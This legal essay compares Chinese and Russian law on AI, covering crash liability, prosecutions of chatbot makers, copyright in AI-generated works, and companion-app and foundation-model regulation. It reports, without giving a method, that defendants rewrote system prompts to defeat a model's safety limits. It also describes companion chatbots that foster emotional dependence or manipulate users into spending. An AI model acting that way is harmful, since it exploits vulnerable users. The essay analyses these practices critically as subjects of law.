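A person using driver assistance is still the driver, and Chinese courts have punished people who failed to act as one. In February 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a guiding case, which lower courts are supposed to follow in similar cases, on the conviction of a drunk man. He had switched on the assistance system, fitted a device that simulated hands on the wheel, and gone to sleep in the passenger seat. The court still treated him as the driver, and therefore as guilty of dangerous driving.

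That case was easy because the man's trust in the car was clearly unreasonable. The case of a sober driver who looks away for three seconds on an empty motorway is harder, because he is more sympathetic. *Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents in the Scenario of AI-Assisted Driving* proposes that courts use the reliance doctrine to decide what such a driver still had to watch for, and then ask whether he failed to take over when he should have. If he failed to, he may be guilty of the crime of causing a traffic accident. If a technical defect caused the crash, the manufacturer or AI provider may be guilty of negligently causing death or serious injury, but not of the traffic offence.

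This difference in offences can produce strange results. Under a judicial interpretation of 2000, a driver who kills one person ordinarily commits the traffic offence only if he bears main or full responsibility for the accident. If he bears equal responsibility, at least three people must have died. Ordinary negligent killing has no such threshold. An engineer who was 20% responsible for one death could in theory go to prison while a driver who was 50% responsible faced no criminal punishment. The article therefore suggests applying the traffic thresholds to manufacturers and providers when they share fault with a driver. This seems right, although families may find it hard to accept that none of three careless parties is criminally liable.

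### The makers of Alien Chat

The best-known Chinese prosecution over AI concerns Alien Chat, a companion app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support through conversations with AI characters. Its makers connected it to a language model developed abroad and wrote system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything, to overcome the model's moral limits. According to the *Yangtse Evening Post*'s report on the appeal (2026), the app had about 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom had paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan.

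Police detained two of the makers in April 2024 after a user complained. Examiners sampled 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene, involving 141 of the users. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to a year and a half.

The authorities had trouble deciding what the crime was. According to Beijing News (2026), police detained one defendant for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved his arrest for producing and disseminating it and for illegally using information networks, but then indicted him only for disseminating it. The trial court convicted him of producing it. The appeal court adjourned its hearing in January 2026, partly to consider whether experts should explain the technology, and on 3 December 2026 it settled on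 both producing and disseminating. The sentences stayed the same, as Chinese law treats these as variants of one offence with one scale of penalties.

"Producing" is an awkward word for what the makers did, because they never saw most of the text and the users typed half of every conversation. "Disseminating" is awkward too, since each chat went only to one person, who had helped to write it. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, gave the fullest defence of "producing" in a similar case that ended in 2026, according to a *Legal Daily* report on Xinhua's website (2026). Six people, led by a former AI programmer at a large games company, had broken a model's safety limits and sold obscene chats and pictures. They argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that the users acted within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had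 real control over the output and directly caused it.

This reasoning can be reconciled with the apparently contrary decision of the Hangzhou Internet Court, which spared a chatbot company liability partly because a provider cannot adequately control what a model generates. Nobody in Yuyao controlled any particular sentence or picture, but the defendants had worked to make obscene output likely and had charged for it. They intended the kind of content, if not each output, whereas the Hangzhou company did not set out to produce a mistake about a college campus.

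The same reasoning would not apply to a provider that left its safety limits in place but whose users found a way around them. Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, reports that legal experts wanted clearer safety protocols for providers after the Alien Chat conviction. The largest uncertainty concerns a company that knows what its users are doing and has not encouraged it, but is slow to stop it because they pay. Prosecutors could then consider the separate offence of refusing to carry out network-security duties, which requires, among other things, that the company has failed to correct the problem after a regulator ordered it to.

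Sentencing also needs adjustment, because the law measures seriousness partly by quantity, and a machine can produce large quantities with little effort. The Yuyao model made more than 370,000 still pictures and 6,000 animated ones but brought in only about 170,000 yuan. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said courts should discount numbers inflated by the technology and distinguish pictures ordered privately by one customer from those spread in public. The six defendants received sentences of three years and one month to three years and ten months. The main defendant in Shanghai received four years, although his app had taken in more than twenty times as much money.

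## Who owns what an AI system produces

The court in Yuyao had to decide whether an app's users or its makers had "produced" obscene pictures. Judges face a similar question when somebody claims copyright in a picture that an AI system made. Copyright in Russia and China requires an original human contribution, so even if judges call the AI a tool, they have to establish what the person typed, chose and rejected, and what the software did on its own.

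### A law firm's report and a robot's stock-market story

In 2018 the Beijing law firm Feilin published a statistical report on court cases in the film industry. Someone reposted it without the firm's name on Baidu's blogging platform, and Feilin sued Baidu. Baidu argued that a legal database had generated the report from a few search terms. The Beijing Internet Court compared Feilin's report with one that the database produced from the same search. The texts differed, so in 2019 the court accepted that the firm had written its own and awarded it 1,560 yuan, including costs. The court did not protect the charts, because their shapes followed from the data.

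The court then considered who would own the database's automatic report. It accepted that such a report could show some originality but held that a work needs a human creator. The software's developer had not run the search, and the user had only entered keywords, so neither had expressed anything personal in the report and neither could sign it as author. The court nevertheless thought the user had an interest worth protecting, because the user had paid for the software and had a reason to circulate the report. It left unclear what kind of right this was.

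Later in 2019 a district court in Shenzhen ruled for Tencent, whose program Dreamwriter had written a short article on a morning's trading in Shanghai. Another company's website had copied the article the same day. The program took about two minutes to write it, and no human intervened during that time. The judges refused to consider those two minutes alone, because this would in effect make the software the creator. They looked at what Tencent's staff had done beforehand, such as selecting data, setting the conditions that triggered an article, and choosing templates, and found that these choices were directly connected to the article's wording. The court treated Tencent as the author and awarded it 1,500 yuan.

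The two rulings can be reconciled because Tencent both designed and used its system, whereas in the Feilin case one company designed the software and another ran the search, and the court thought neither contribution was enough for authorship. But the reasoning about Dreamwriter depends on an old kind of software. An editor who writes the template "The index rose by X%" has written most of the resulting sentence, but the developers of a modern language model don't write the sentences it produces.

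### Li's picture

The leading case is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023). On 24 February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. He posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu, labelled as AI work. A few days later Liu used it to illustrate a poem on a blog, without Li's permission and without the watermark. Li asked for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

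Li submitted a video reproducing his steps. He had downloaded a base model for Asian faces and a small add-on model for women in traditional dress. He typed a list of things he wanted, such as film grain and evening light, and a much longer list of things he did not, such as cartoons and malformed hands. He also set several numbers, including the random seed, which fixes the visual noise that the program turns into a picture. After seeing the first result, he reduced the add-on model's influence, lowered the seed by one, and then added nine more descriptive terms. He published the fourth picture.

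Under Article 3 of China's Copyright Law, a work must belong to literature, art or science, have a form of expression, be an "intellectual achievement" and be original. The portrait met the first two conditions. The judges found that it met the third because Li had invested intellectual effort in designing the figure, choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and selecting an image. They held that "mechanical" achievements, where anyone following the same procedure would get the same result, are not original. A user's personal expression, they held, is clearer when his request differs more from other people's and describes the picture's elements and layout more specifically. They added that courts must judge this case by case.

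The court ruled for Li and ordered a public apology and payment of 500 yuan, according to CIPToday's *BIC rules on copyright dispute over AI-generated image* (2023). In *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright protection for AI artworks*, Hogan Lovells considers the reasoning more favourable to AI output than that of the film-report case. Under the working test since then, the user is the author if his prompts and choices show personal intellectual effort.

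The test is sensible, but the evidence that Li met it was thinner than it first appears. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (2024) stresses that Li chose and arranged more than 150 prompts. Most of them were on the list of unwanted things, and the judgment records that Li copied that list, except for one short group, from a stranger's post in an online forum. Copying the list was still a choice, but it is weak evidence of Li's personality.

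The judges also relied on a demonstration in which Li changed individual prompts or settings and got different pictures, and they concluded that the result was not mechanical. But Li's third step, lowering the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199, also gave a different picture, and subtracting one from a seed is not personal expression. The demonstration proves that the result depends on the input, but not that Li had any idea how a given change would alter the picture. His best evidence was that he looked at each result and carried on until he was satisfied, much as a photographer takes several shots and keeps one.

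The judges accepted that the model, not Li, had basically "drawn" the lines and colours. They compared Li to someone who commissions a painting, and acknowledged that the painter, not the client, is generally the author in such cases. They distinguished Li's case because a painter has a will and puts his own judgment into the picture, whereas present AI models have no free will and are not legal subjects. They therefore treated the model as Li's tool, which left Li as the only candidate for author.

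Li's authorship therefore depends partly on the machine's lack of a will. If he had sent the same lists to a human illustrator, his contribution would have been identical, but the illustrator would have been the author. Critics such as Wang Qian of East China University of Political Science and Law conclude that the user is not the author either, because prompts, like a client's instructions, do not determine the actual lines and colours. The judges answered mainly on policy grounds, arguing that copyright exists to encourage creation and that people now create with these tools. They also limited their reasoning to the present stage of the technology. If a court ever found that a model had a will, the same comparison would make the user a client rather than the author.

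The court quickly rejected the other candidates for authorship. The model could not be the author because Article 11 allows only humans, legal persons and unincorporated organisations, the same three kinds of subject as in the Civil Code. Its designers had made the tool but had no part in making this picture, and in their licence they had given up any claim to the output.

### When the user cannot prove it

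In 2025 Chinese courts refused protection to users who could not show what they had contributed. In Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, a man surnamed Feng used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of a butterfly-shaped child's chair, then sued over similar chairs. He lost because he could not reproduce the pictures in court or provide adequate records of how he had made and adjusted them. The Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim to an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant because the claimant offered only a simulation made afterwards instead of the original prompts and drafts.

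Neither court rejected the test from Li's case; the claimants lost because they lacked proof. Li's video was also a reconstruction made afterwards, but his software ran with a known model, settings and seed, so it could regenerate the disputed picture, and that may be the difference. Users of an online service often cannot do this, because the company may change the model at any time. So two people could take equal care in making their pictures, and only the one with better records would own hers.

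Even a user who wins a copyright case may gain little. In 2024 a court in Changshu protected a picture of a half-heart balloon whose reflection in water completed the heart. Its maker, surnamed Lin, had generated it with Midjourney and edited it by hand. The court ordered a company that had posted the picture to pay 10,000 yuan. But it did not stop companies from building a real half-heart balloon, because Lin could not own the idea of half a heart. If a user mainly contributes an idea and the model supplies the details, copyright protects the part to which the user contributed least.

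### What the Supreme People's Court settled

The SPC Opinions of September 2026 leave open whether AI output can have copyright. Liu Yan reports that Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual-property division, explained that views had differed widely during drafting, both on this question and on whether developers may train models on other people's works without permission. The court intends to gather more experience from trials before it makes rules. Until then, judges elsewhere in China can decide whether to follow the Beijing test.

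The court did make rules for AI output that copies an earlier work. Nobody can escape liability merely because an AI system generated the copy. Judges set each party's responsibility according to its control and duty of care, considering its role in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions it took and what it earned. A user who knew or should have known the earlier work and generates something substantially similar infringes copyright, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

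Earlier cases show how these factors can point to different people. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, summarise three of them, two about the Japanese superhero Ultraman:

| Court | What users did | Who was liable |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, February 2024 | Typed instructions containing "Ultraman" | The platform, for copying and adapting the character: 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou, 2024 | Uploaded Ultraman pictures, trained an add-on model and shared it | The platform, for contributing to users' infringement: 30,000 yuan |
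| Shanghai, November 2025 | One user trained and published an add-on model of an animated character, Medusa | The user; the platform had taken reasonable care |

The Guangzhou ruling can be reconciled with Li's case. Typing prompts made Li the author of his portrait, but a user who types "Ultraman" supplies none of the details of the character's face or costume. The platform's system supplies them, and the court held the platform directly liable. In Shanghai, the user had fed in the pictures himself. The Guangzhou and Shanghai results both follow from asking who contributed the protected details, which is also a better question for authorship than how many words somebody typed.

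The Opinions also divide the burden of proof. A copyright owner who sues a developer or provider must show that the system generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer who denies infringement must then provide evidence about the model's training data, training process and operation, because nobody else can get it.

According to People's Court Daily, the court considers an invention involving AI eligible for patent protection if it uses technical means that follow natural laws to solve a technical problem. A person who used AI to make the invention is its inventor if he made a creative contribution to its substantive features.

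Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent for a glue that holds at –40°C. The agent proposes thousands of compounds, tests them in simulation and recommends one, which works. If the chemist narrowed the search to an unusual family of compounds, or saw how to alter the recommended one so that it would stick to steel, she probably has a claim. If she only stated the problem and read out the answer, her creative contribution is hard to identify. As AI systems do more of the research, the second case will become more common. The rule then gives her a reason to exaggerate her part, which a patent office would find hard to detect. The court settled that the inventor must be a human but, as with copyright, left judges to decide how much the human must do.

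### A deepfake in Moscow

Under Article 1228 of the Russian Civil Code, the author of an intellectual result is the citizen whose creative labour produced it. Article 1347 applies the same principle to inventions. Russian law is stricter than Chinese law here, because a company cannot be an author even by legal fiction. It can only acquire rights from people, such as its employees. Under Russian law, Tencent would therefore have had to show which members of staff wrote the Dreamwriter article and how their rights passed to it.

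The best-known Russian case, number A40-200471/2023 in the Moscow commercial court, concerned a comic video. According to The Insider, it shows a man with the face of the actor Keanu Reeves who keeps going back home to check whether he has switched off the iron, and finally takes the iron with him. Reface Technologies, which owned the rights to the video, sued Business Analytics, the company behind the marketing service Roistat, for using it in an advertisement. Business Analytics argued that a neural network had made the video, so nobody had copyright in it.

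Reface answered by naming the people involved. Gorodissky's *Prosecuting illegal video content and AI aspects* (2024) lists a scriptwriter, a director who also operated the camera, a motion designer and an actor, and reports that the software replaced the actor's face only at the last stage. In November 2023 the court treated the deepfake technology as an additional tool for editing video and awarded Reface the full 500,000 roubles it had asked for. The Intellectual Property Court later upheld the award, according to Zuykov's *Court recognizes deepfake video as subject to copyright law*.

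This was an easier case than Li's, since the video would have qualified as a work even without AI. It does not settle what happens when a person only types prompts. The closest guidance comes from Russia's Supreme Court. Zuykov summarises its rule that an author may use technical means, but that what automatic devices produce without human creativity has no copyright. Someone who types "a cat" and accepts the first picture would presumably have no copyright in it.

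Russian law presumes that a result of intellectual activity is creative unless the person disputing this proves otherwise. In China, Feng lost his butterfly chair case because he could not document his contribution. In Russia, the chair company might have had to prove that he had contributed nothing creative, although only Feng knew what he had typed. The burden of proving fault differs between the two countries in the same way, but on creativity the Russian rule favours the party who holds the evidence. A judge could soften this by holding a claimant's refusal to show his prompts against him.

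### Works "created by an automated system"

Article 13 of the March 2026 draft of the Russian AI law would have changed the starting point. The law firm KKMP's *The Ministry of Digital Development Presents a Bill on AI* (2026) summarises it as protecting any original creation that meets the usual criteria, whether a human or an automated system created it. BGP Litigation, which welcomes the provision as bringing clarity, gives a milder summary, in which protection would not depend on how much AI was involved. Under BGP Litigation's summary, a designer who relies heavily on AI would keep her rights, while under KKMP's, a picture could have copyright even if no human had created it.

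Sukhanov reads the draft in the second way. He objects that it directly contradicts Articles 1228 and 1347 of the Code and the international conventions on creative works that Russia has joined, all of which assume a human author. He adds that a new kind of protected object would have required extending the closed list in Article 1225, yet the drafters stated in their explanatory note that no existing law needed changing. He also suspects that the draft is another attempt to recognise AI indirectly as a legal subject, at least for some intellectual property rights.

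But he is mainly angry about how the draft treated works made by people. It would have let developers extract information from protected works to train AI, without a contract or payment, if they had a lawful copy or the work was publicly available. The companies offering AI services would have settled who owned the output in their contracts with developers and users, and the writers and artists whose works were used to train the model would have had no part in those contracts. Sukhanov remarks that AI would hardly take an interest in any of this, but its developers and users would.

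Parliament removed the provisions on copyright in AI-created works after the presidential council's criticism, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Russian AI law that the president signed in July kept two pieces:

- Anyone who offers a large foundation model for use must tell users who owns the rights to the results they obtain with it, and on what terms they may use them. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists this as a duty to notify.
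- Developers may train on protected works without infringing copyright, but only for models with "sovereign" or "national" status, which the law reserves for Russian-controlled developers. They need a lawful copy or a work that is openly accessible, so they may not bypass a paywall. The law does not provide for payment.

The first duty is less useful to users than it sounds, because a notice that "all rights belong to you" cannot create a right that the Civil Code does not recognise. If a bakery generates a logo from a one-word prompt and a competitor copies it, the bakery's agreement with the AI company does not bind the competitor, who never signed it. The bakery's copyright still depends on whether a human did something creative.

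### Rights without an author

Sukhanov's suspicion raises the question of whether protecting AI output without a human author would implicitly make the AI a legal subject. Under the Russian Code, the exclusive right arises first with the author, who can then transfer it. If a statute protects a picture "created by an automated system" without saying who first holds the right, either nobody holds it and the protection has no effect, or the system holds it and is to that extent a legal subject. Sukhanov is right that the draft left this gap. User agreements could not fill it, because a company cannot transfer a right it never received.

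A legislature can close the gap in ownership with one sentence naming a human or a company as the first owner. The Russian Civil Code already does something similar for databases by giving whoever invests substantially in compiling one a right against copying, even if no one was creative. In 2023 Ukraine introduced a separate right for computer-generated objects, which belongs to people and companies, not to the program. Such rights reward investment, so they don't require the machine to be a legal subject.

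It is also unclear whether such a right is worth having. Copyright is meant to encourage people to create, which is irrelevant to a program but may matter to its owner. But a system that can make thousands of pictures an hour could also fill the market with protected pictures that human artists must avoid copying. In Li's case, the defendant submitted an offer of more than 12,000 AI pictures for 9.9 yuan, which suggests that such pictures were plentiful.

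Making the AI system itself an author is a separate question, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology addressed in comments to the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The ministry called rights and obligations "two sides of a coin" and argued that anyone who wants AI to own patents must first establish whether it can bear responsibility. It asked whether the developers would take on the risks if the AI could not. It regarded AI that assists a designer as a general design tool, subject to the ordinary rules.

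The ministry's principle is too broad as a statement of law, since a newborn child can inherit a patent and has few duties to others. But an AI owner, like the child, would need a guardian and money for the patent office's fees, and whoever provided them could simply own the patent. The ministry's question also arises outside China. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, American courts refused to let an applicant register copyright in a picture with a machine as its only author.

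The ministry also asked about moral rights, which protect the author's personal tie to the work, such as the right to be named and the right to object to distortion. It listed three possibilities: the AI has these rights, its designers have them, or such works carry none. The first would give a machine a claim to respect, which is much closer to personhood than a share of the royalties. The second would let an engineer object to changes in a poem she has never read. The third fits a right based on investment. It also avoids the problem of duration, because ordinary copyright lasts until fifty years after the author's death in China and seventy in Russia, and a program has no date of death.

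## What the two states require of AI developers and providers

Courts decide who owns a picture or pays for a crash after the event. Regulators can assign responsibility earlier, through rules that name a company, set out what it must do before and while it offers a product, and let officials punish it for failing, even if nobody has been harmed. This is useful where harm builds up slowly or is spread thinly over many people. But fines go to the state, so an injured person still has to claim compensation separately.

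Since 2022, China has gradually imposed duties on AI developers and providers through a series of measures issued by government agencies. Russia's government proposed a broad set of duties in March 2026 but had dropped most of them by July.

### China's chain of duties

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, began with rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. A company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm within ten working days of launch. It must give the algorithm's type and field of use and submit a risk self-assessment. Filing is not an official endorsement, but it lets the regulator know which company to contact when something goes wrong.

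The Interim Measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, pictures, sound or video to the public in China, including through an interface for other companies' software. They do not apply to institutions that only develop such systems or use them internally. Under Article 9, the provider has the responsibility of a *producer* of online content, so it answers to the regulator even for text that none of its staff has seen. The criminal courts in the Alien Chat and Yuyao cases reached a similar result through much longer arguments.

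Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids, among other things, calls to overthrow the state, ethnic hatred and obscenity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service. The duty on accuracy is weaker. An April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee, but the final version requires providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

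Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment. A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for it. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses all questions about history.

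A company could pass its assessment with a score of 90% and still lose in court over one of the failed answers, because under the Hangzhou Internet Court's rule one prohibited output is enough to show fault.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. One label must be visible or audible, and another, hidden in the file's data, identifies the provider. Platforms look for the hidden label and warn viewers that a post is, or may be, AI-generated. People who post such content must declare it. A user can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's own duty to label and then keep a record for at least six months. The hidden label could help the victim of a fake video identify the company whose system made it. However, swindlers have a strong motive to remove the label, and taking a screenshot or re-recording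 the video usually does so.

### Companion apps

The newest Chinese rules in this series concern chatbots that act as friends or lovers. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued measures on human-like interactive AI, which took effect on 15 July. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, calls them the first national regulation devoted to such services. The measures cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction by simulating a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication. They do not cover customer-service bots, study aids and work assistants that involve no such interaction.

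Article 8 lists seven kinds of prohibited conduct. Some of the prohibitions, such as the one on content that endangers state security, are familiar from other internet rules. Under the new ones, a service may not pander to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, damage users' relationships with real people, or manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions. Article 14 forbids providers to offer minors virtual relatives or partners.

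These bans apply to how a system behaves, so the regulator can act before anyone is injured. Roeingh mentions an 84-year-old woman in Hubei who fell in love with an AI character, talked to it for ten hours a day and wrote it love letters. If her family sued under the ordinary fault rule, they would have to quantify her loss and show that the app had caused it, whereas a regulator could act on the app's design alone.

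Providers must also remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, and they may not make it hard to leave a conversation. If a user speaks of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, but it may also lead some people to stop confiding in the app. A security assessment is required at launch, after major technical changes, and once a service has one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

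The fines are small, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) if a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. They are small because agency measures have low legal rank, and the State Council caps the fines that agencies may create on their own authority. An order to suspend the service is a greater threat to large companies.

In response to the requirements, Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion feature on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qianwen did so on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang. Roeingh reports that some parents were relieved, while some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives.

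Roeingh approves of much of this and thinks China protected companion users better than Europe did, but criticises the vague phrase "sustained emotional interaction", which left providers to decide what it covered. The measures have been hard on adults who liked their companions or were helped by them, because a large company can respond to a vague rule by closing the whole feature. The age checks are also weak and may not stop a determined fourteen-year-old. Maoxiang's privacy policy provides only that the app "may" verify a user's age, and a child can borrow someone else's identity document.

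### The scholars' draft and the missing statute

Each Chinese measure deals with one kind of service and places most duties on the provider. This suits a company that trains and runs its own chatbot, but it works less well for a hospital that offers patients a model downloaded from another company, since the hospital cannot fix problems in how the model was trained.

The scholars' draft AI law of 2024 would spread the duties more widely. In CSET's translation, Article 3 requires developers, providers and users all to prevent and control ethical risks, and the draft makes each of them liable for misuse in certain situations. Developers and providers would do most of the safety work, with heavier duties for "critical AI", such as systems in important infrastructure or systems that strongly affect people's lives and liberty. Users would mainly gain rights. In the hospital's case, the regulator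 could require the developer to fix the model and the hospital to supervise its use.

The draft would also apply to activities abroad that may affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people in China. A foreign developer without an office in China could have duties under it, though these might be hard to enforce.

Professors wrote this draft, and the government has been slow to produce its own. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025, and in June 2026 the government was still preparing to draft one. An amendment in force since January 2026 added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but the article mostly commits the state to supporting research and improving oversight.

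This slowness has some justification, since agencies can replace a measure within months and a statute written in 2023 would probably have overlooked AI agents and companions. The drawback is that agencies cannot create large fines or rewrite the rules on compensation.

### How the Russian bill shrank

Russia's government started with a general statute. The March 2026 draft, published on 18 March, covered the development, deployment and use of AI throughout the economy, but generally not for defence and state security. According to BGP Litigation, it gave each participant its own duties:

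- Developers had to remove features that could lead to discrimination, document how the model worked and model its risks.
- Operators had to test for unlawful uses, keep a log of incidents, and suspend a system at once if it threatened people, property or the environment.
- Owners of AI services had to tell people that they were dealing with AI and limit the generation of illegal content.
- Users were not to get round the safety mechanisms.

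The draft also gave people affected by an autonomous decision the right to demand an explanation and a review involving a human, and it let the government require some businesses to offer a service without AI. State bodies could use only "trusted" models in their information systems and important infrastructure. To count as trusted, a model had to be on a register and meet the security requirements of the FSB, the domestic security service, and of FSTEC, the agency for technical protection of information.

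Public consultation closed on 15 April, according to dig.watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. More than 150 experts had taken part, including representatives of the oil company Rosneft and the Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs* (2026) reports that large companies saw serious risks for business and the public.

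On 23 April, the presidential council on civil legislation raised legal objections in a formal opinion, saying it could not support the draft. Sukhanov attributes the refusal to the contradictions he criticises in his own article, chiefly over liability (Article 11) and intellectual property (Article 13). The council added that the draft could not in principle replace or change the existing system of private-law rules.

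In May the government revised the most disputed provisions. National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the revised bill let developers train on any available data but kept the category of trusted models. By late June the drafters had dropped that category, made labelling optional, and left liability and authorship for later, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July under a new title about "supporting the development" of AI. The president signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ (AEB, *Russia adopted its first AI law*, 2026).

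| | March 2026 draft | Law signed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Large foundation models |
| Compensation for harm | Shares according to fault | No rules, so the Civil Code applies |
| State systems | Trusted models only | Government may reserve uses for sovereign or national models |
| Labels on AI-generated audio and video | Compulsory, with exceptions by contract | Optional |
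| People affected by AI decisions | Explanation and human review | No such rights in this law |
| Start | September 2027 | September 2026, main duties from March 2027 |

Denuo attributes the removals to the council's criticism. That is convincing for liability and authorship, which were the council's own subjects, but less so for trusted models, which were still in the May version, a month after the council's opinion. Pressure from business probably explains more of their removal.

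### Large foundation models and traditional values

The Russian AI law defines a large foundation model as a program that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level, handles many different tasks, serves as a basis for other software and has at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Firm.One's *Law on Supporting the Development of AI Technologies* (2026), a guide by a Russian law firm, lists ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples, along with the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat. The size threshold is low compared with the models that businesses use, which Denuo puts at 3 billion parameters and above. The law does not cover specialised systems, whatever their effects, so it may not apply to a program that rejects job applicants even though it covers a small general chatbot.

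Falling within the definition has few consequences by itself. As Pepeliaev Group explains, only developers of "sovereign" or "national" models must take security measures, set rules for operating the model and keep technical documents that allow others to assess its safety. Other companies that offer a large foundation model need to do little more than inform users about rights in the results and let them add a label. The law therefore resembles a bargain in which developers accept control and checks in return for state support and access to data. The government can make this bargain hard to refuse by deciding where only sovereign and national models are allowed.

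For a model to qualify as either sovereign or national, the Russian state or Russian citizens without another nationality must control more than half of the votes in the company. Russian-owned data centres in Russia must process users' requests and store the data. The developer of a sovereign model must do every stage of the work itself and be able to repeat the whole process, including the training. A national model may include foreign components under an open licence. An official of the Ministry of Digital Development gave GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model and YandexGPT as a national one, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Federation Council Approves Basic Law on Supporting AI* (2026).

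Both kinds of model must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, a strong family, mercy, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko defends the check in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), where he speaks of giving Russian AI "its own color" and encouraging its use in critical fields.

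The Russian law leaves the procedure to the government. It is fairly easy to test whether a chatbot insults war veterans, but hard to know what would count as a failure of mercy. The advantage of China's test is that a company can run it in advance and count the results. Without something similar, a Russian developer cannot know whether it would lose its status over one unwelcome answer. Denuo mentions that many businesses build on Qwen and DeepSeek, so the developer of a Russian national model might start from a Chinese model already adjusted to core socialist values and then have to show that it respects Russian ones.

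The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but its provisions on sovereign and national models, developers' duties and labels start on 1 March 2027. Systems already created or in operation have a transition period until 1 September 2032. The Moskva news agency's *State Duma Adopts Law on Supporting AI* (2026) reports that federal laws or presidential acts may set special rules for defence, policing, diplomacy and "state administration". Such rules could exempt many of the uses in which citizens have the least choice about dealing with AI.

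Some of what parliament removed may return. Pavel Krasheninnikov, who co-chairs the codification council and heads the Duma's committee on legislation, has called the law only the beginning. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Rules Proposed for Using Works to Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes amendments to the Civil Code that the council considered in November 2026. Developers would need a contract with the author or an open licence, or would have to pay compensation through a collecting society, and authors could forbid the use of their works. Labels on generative AI output would become compulsory, and rights in that output would depend on a human creative contribution. The council wants the amendments to start on 1 March 2027 as well. If they pass, developers will lose the free training on open works that the July law promised before they can use it.

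### Answering to the state and answering to victims

Supporters of the Russian law mostly defend its brevity. Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma, says in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *State Duma Adopts AI Law* (2026) that legislators deliberately left out detail so that the rules could develop with the technology and Russia would not lose the global race. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, expects the government to add the missing detail through subordinate acts.

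Critics reply that the important parts are missing. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) points out that the law declares a risk-based approach without defining any levels of risk or saying who is responsible for damage. The IT expert Roman Mezentsev asks in Rossiyskaya Gazeta whether the user, the company that deployed the model or its developer should pay for a hallucination, and he wants bank customers to be able to have a human review automated credit decisions. Business FM's *Kasperskaya Criticises the Revised AI Bill* (2026) adds that the bill could entrench the largest companies.

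People facing automated credit decisions have more protection than Mezentsev's complaint suggests. The law on personal data already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, normally requiring written consent, and BGP Litigation thought the March draft protected people less well than that law does. The critics are right that a framework law should still address compensation, because the question of who pays does not go out of date as details such as test methods do. Subordinate acts cannot settle that question because they rank below the Civil Code, so it falls to parliament and the courts. In May 2026 the Supreme Court announced a nationwide review of rulings involving AI, including those on liability and damages, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026).

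If a companion app plays on a lonely man's feelings until he spends 60,000 yuan on virtual gifts, it may breach China's ban on emotional manipulation. The regulator can fine the provider or suspend the service even if the man doesn't complain. He gets none of the fine, and to recover his money he normally has to prove fault, although the breach would be good evidence of it. Russia's AI law has no such ban, but if he sues there, the company has to prove that it was not at fault, and consumer law may also help him. China's rules are therefore more likely to keep him from encountering such an app, but on paper he is more likely to get his money back in Russia.

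Complying with regulation can also protect a company by helping to show that it took care, as the on-screen warnings did in the case of the imaginary campus. This is fair when the rules address the kind of harm the claimant suffered. But China's most precise requirements concern forbidden content, and a chatbot that answers political questions exactly as the standard demands may still give dangerous advice about medicines. A judge hearing a patient's claim should give the company little credit for meeting that standard.

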